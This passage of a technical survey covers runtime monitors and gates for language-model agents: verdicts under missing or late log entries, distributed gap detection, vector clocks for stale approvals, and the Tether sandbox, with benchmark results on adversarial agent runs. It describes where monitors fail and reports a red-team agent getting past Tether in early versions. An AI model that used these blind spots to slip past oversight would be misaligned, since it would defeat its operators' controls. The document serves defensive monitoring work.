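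The payment violates R3 in one of the two cases and complies with it in the other. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) extends the three-valued verdicts to such situations by considering every execution consistent with the observations, not only every continuation of a known prefix. If the gate allows e4, the verdict on R3 is therefore unknown.

The gate still has to allow or block e4. A cautious gate blocks any call that would be a violation in at least one possible state. It remains sound because the true state is always among the possible ones, but it is no longer transparent, because it blocks e4 even if the user has not revoked access and R3 permits the payment. A permissive gate blocks only calls that would be violations in every possible state. It remains transparent but is no longer sound, because it allows e4 even if the user has revoked access. For irreversible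 payments, the cautious gate is usually the better choice.

The main drawback of the cautious approach is that a single gap can block payments for the rest of the session. Under R3, no later event restores access, so "access revoked" remains possible until somebody recovers the missing entry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) uses the cautious approach for agents that learn by trial and error, and warns that it may block all actions. The more lenient rule G(send → (¬revoke S approve)) avoids this problem because a new approval leads from both possible states to the same one, in which the assistant may pay. The gate can therefore ask the user for a new approval.

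Limits on what the gap can contain also help. For R2, suppose exactly one entry is missing after e3 and the bank rejects payments above 250. A's total is then between 200 and 450. A cautious gate would block e4, which could bring the total to 700, but it would allow a payment of 50.

*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) applies the same idea to monitors that have to skip events. These monitors keep partial information about the skipped events instead of trying to predict them. In the payments example, one extra bit recording whether the user sent a message during the gap could be enough to rule out a revocation.

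Sometimes a monitor can infer a hidden event from its consequences. Bollig calls a system diagnosable if the observer always eventually learns that the hidden event has occurred. Suppose the bank rejects payments only after a revocation:

- If a rejection always follows within two steps, the monitor learns of the revocation within two steps.
- If a rejection is certain but can take any number of steps, the monitor eventually learns of the revocation, but nobody can say by when.
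- If the bank never rejects anything, sessions with and without a revocation look identical, and the monitor never learns of it.

This analysis requires a model of the whole system, which operators usually lack for a language-model agent. But they may be able to describe the relevant part, such as how the bank responds to a revocation.

### Late messages and a third truth value

A late log entry can fill a gap after the monitor has evaluated later events. The 2017 work by Basin and colleagues on out-of-order data streams therefore gives formulas three truth values: true, false and unknown. Here "unknown" also covers gaps in the past, whereas the inconclusive verdict in the earlier sections comes only from events that haven't happened yet.

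The monitor represents its knowledge as a sequence of known moments and unknown intervals. Before the session starts, the sequence is one unknown interval that covers all of time. The monitor can then update it in three ways. If it receives a report of an event at a given moment, it splits the interval around that moment in two and puts the event between the parts. If it receives data about an event, it adds the data to that event. If it receives confirmation that nothing happened in an interval, it deletes the interval.

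Suppose the monitor has received an approval from minute 1 and a payment from minute 5, but knows nothing about the time between them. R3 requires revoke → G ¬send at every event. For a possible event in the gap, "revoke" is unknown and G ¬send is false, because the payment at minute 5 comes later. An implication from unknown to false is itself unknown. Two kinds of news could settle the matter:

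- A revocation from minute 3 arrives late. The implication now goes from true to false, so it is false, and R3 is violated.
- The log confirms that nothing happened between minutes 1 and 5. The monitor deletes the gap, and this payment no longer raises doubts about a revocation in that period. R3 as a whole is still unknown, since the session continues.

Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never reverses a verdict of true or false, provided that no component sends false messages. An operator can therefore act on a reported violation without waiting for late entries. A monitor can also sometimes reach a verdict despite gaps. For example, if the log contains a revocation followed by a payment, R3 is false whatever else happened.

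The method misses some verdicts because it computes a formula's value from the values of its parts, so revoke ∨ ¬revoke is unknown whenever "revoke" is, even though it is always true. Basin and colleagues accept this because anticipatory monitoring is impossible for their logic, whose satisfiability problem is undecidable. Computing their weaker verdicts is PSPACE-complete, but takes only polynomial time without data. Their prototype processes hundreds of events per second when messages arrive out of order.

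### How a monitor learns that something is missing

A monitor can treat a gap as unknown only if it detects the gap. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study monitors that combine events from several sources, while an adversary can delay or suppress messages but not alter them. They prove that for rules whose violations involve at least two sources, no monitor can have all of these properties:

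- Soundness: it never reports compliance when the rule is violated, and never reports a violation when there is none.
- Decisiveness: it never answers "unknown".
- Availability: it answers by a fixed deadline.

R3 illustrates the proof. Revocations come from the user interface, and payments come from the software that runs the agent. In one session, the user revokes access, the adversary suppresses the message, and the assistant pays. In another, the user does nothing and the assistant pays. The monitor receives the same events in both sessions, so it must give the same answer at the deadline. The only sound answer is "unknown", because "violation" would be wrong in the second session and "no violation" would be wrong in the first.

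If each source numbers its events, the monitor can detect many gaps. For example, if events 1, 2 and 4 arrive, event 3 must exist but has not arrived. Numbering alone does not reveal the loss of a source's latest event, so each source also regularly reports the time and its highest event number so far. If a report does not arrive before a timeout, the monitor marks that source as unavailable.

The monitor then limits its verdicts to the period that all sources have confirmed. For example, it might report that no violation had occurred by 10:05. This is enough for an audit, but a gate that receives a proposed payment at 10:06 must account for revocations up to that moment. It has to request a fresh report from the user interface before releasing the payment, and block the payment if none arrives.

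Kekatos and colleagues tested these mechanisms on a swarm of four robots with a language model as planner. In all nine incidents, separate monitors on each robot wrongly reported compliance, because no single robot's events contained the whole violation. Two payments assistants could break a shared version of R2 in the same way, by paying A 300 each. A central monitor that could not detect gaps made three such errors, and the full protocol made none. The protocol made one error without numbering and two without timeouts, so neither mechanism can replace the other.

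The regular reports used only 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period. Without them, the monitor wrongly indicated compliance 25 times in 72 checks. With them, it never did so, but it returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks. A cautious gate would have blocked calls at those moments. The swarm was small, and the tests of reporting overhead used simulated timing, so the rates may differ in other systems.

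Whether a loss leaves a gap in the numbering also depends on who assigns the numbers. Suppose an intermediate service collects the entries, numbers them and forwards them to the monitor. If that service fails with unsent entries, its replacement starts a new sequence, and no gap appears. In the swarm experiment, such a loss went undetected for 22 time steps, the rest of the mission. When the robots numbered their own events, it went undetected for 7 steps, until the affected robot's next message. Limiting verdicts to the confirmed period removed all the false reports, but the verdicts were then 4.3 steps old on average. To recover the lost entries, the robots also had to keep each one until the final monitor, not just the intermediate service, confirmed its receipt.

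### An approval that is out of date

When several agents work together, even a log without gaps can be misleading. Bollig (2026) argues in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* that an agent's decision can depend only on events that are causally visible to it, meaning its own past events and any events connected to it by a chain of delivered messages.

Suppose three agents share the payments work. The approver handles the user's decisions, the clerk reads invoices, and the payer sends money.

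1. The approver records the user's approval of A and sends it to the payer, but the message is delayed.
2. The user withdraws the approval. The approver records this and tells the clerk.
3. The clerk sends the payer an invoice from A.
4. The delayed approval reaches the payer.
5. The payer decides whether to pay.

A monitor that reads the payer's messages in order of arrival would allow the payment because it finds an invoice followed by an approval, even though the approval is older than the withdrawal.

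Bollig's monitor avoids this mistake with vector clocks. Each agent keeps a separate count for each agent of the events it has learned of, and attaches these counts to each message along with the latest known values of the relevant facts. The approver records the approval (event 1), sends it (2), records the withdrawal (3) and tells the clerk (4).

| The payer receives | Approver count in the message | Payer's count for the approver afterwards | Approver's latest visible status |
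|---|---|---|---|
| the clerk's invoice | 4 | 4 | withdrawn |
| the delayed approval | 2 | 4 | withdrawn |

The clerk's message includes information about the withdrawal, even if its text mentions only the invoice. When the approval arrives with a count of 2, the payer's monitor already has information up to event 4, so it keeps the newer status.

In Causal Past Logic, the condition for paying is

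@Approver(status ≠ withdrawn S status = approved).

The operator @Approver evaluates the formula at the approver's latest visible event. The formula requires an approval that has not since been withdrawn, so it is false here, and the payer does not pay. Another condition can compare the approver's invoice version with the payer's, which prevents the payer from using an approval of an earlier version.

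A merged log can also contain information that the agent could not have had. Suppose the payer decides while the approver's message about the withdrawal is still in transit to both other agents. A log ordered by time shows an approval, a withdrawal and a payment, so the payment looks like a violation. But the payer could not see the withdrawal, so the condition was true. Bollig gives the example of a coding agent that merges a change after its tests have passed, while a message about a later failure is in transit.

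An operator who wants to prevent such payments needs to change the workflow, because the logic only determines what an agent can conclude from the information it has. For example, the operator could make the payer ask the approver for the current status and wait for an answer.

Bollig gives a Lean-checked proof that each agent's local monitor computes the correct value of every condition. The method requires every message between the agents to carry the extra data. A prototype exists, but Bollig leaves tests on realistic agent workflows to future work.

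### Effects inside a command

Coding agents usually have a tool that runs shell commands. The trace then contains the text of a command, but not necessarily what the command does, since it may start a script that reads files and contacts other computers. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, present a gate that finds out by running the command in isolation:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
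2. It records the command's system calls, through which a program asks the operating system to open files, write data or make connections.
3. It translates these into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. It checks the actions against a policy. If they comply, it applies the file changes to the real system and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also stores a label for each file. In the running example, the agent may upload a public status report to an outside site, but not a sensitive inventory.

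| Command | Inferred action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload of a public file | public | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Copy from the inventory to the report | sensitive | allow |
| Upload the report | Upload of a sensitive file | sensitive | refuse |

The two upload commands are identical, so a per-call filter could not distinguish them. The label passes from file to file, so one rule also covers data moved through several intermediate files. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, Amazon's language for temporal rules about agents, which keeps a log of events but no labels. Dogwood has no recursion, so longer chains of copies need more patterns. With m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + m^k patterns.

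System calls show which files a program reads and writes, but not how it uses the data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a transfer of data from the first to the second. This avoids missing a transfer but can cause false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. A run was in scope if all its actions ran in the foreground and Tether could trace and interpret them.

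| Benchmark | In-scope adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 false positives, 50 were changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and 7 were requests to undeclared sites. The other 17 came from commands, such as broad text searches, that opened secret files but did not necessarily use their contents.

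Auto Mode, a language-model judge in the coding agent Claude Code, blocked 91.6% of the adversarial runs and 9.7% of the benign ones. When Sistla and colleagues gave it Tether's policy, those rates fell to 89.2% and 3.5%. Its false positive rate was then slightly lower than Tether's overall 4.7%, but it missed about one adversarial run in nine.

The 100% excludes many runs. Sistla and colleagues describe the out-of-scope runs by shares rather than absolute numbers.

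| Kind of run | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| Uses background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

It is unclear from their wording whether these are shares of all replayable runs or only of the out-of-scope ones. They also excluded runs they could not replay completely. Tether can detect background processes and database access and either block them or ask the user, but it cannot yet tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Blocking them all would interfere with ordinary programming work, and the false positive rates above do not account for this interference.

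The policy may also fit these benchmarks better than it would fit new tasks, because Sistla and colleagues refined it on benchmark traces. They separately tested the software with an agent instructed to get around it. As they fixed the errors the agent exposed, its success rate on in-scope actions fell from 40% to 0% over three versions, though the final figure comes from only ten tasks.

If the payments assistant could run scripts, one of them might contact the bank without producing a send_money event. Tether would hold the request and identify its destination. But the prototype decrypts encrypted web traffic (HTTPS) only for services that the researchers emulate, so with a real bank it could not read the payee for R1 or the amount for R2. *AgentSight* (2025) observes both encrypted traffic and system calls through eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's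 kernel. An operator with a single payment tool could more simply give the bank's credentials only to send_money. A script could not then make a payment without that tool, so every payment would pass through the gate.
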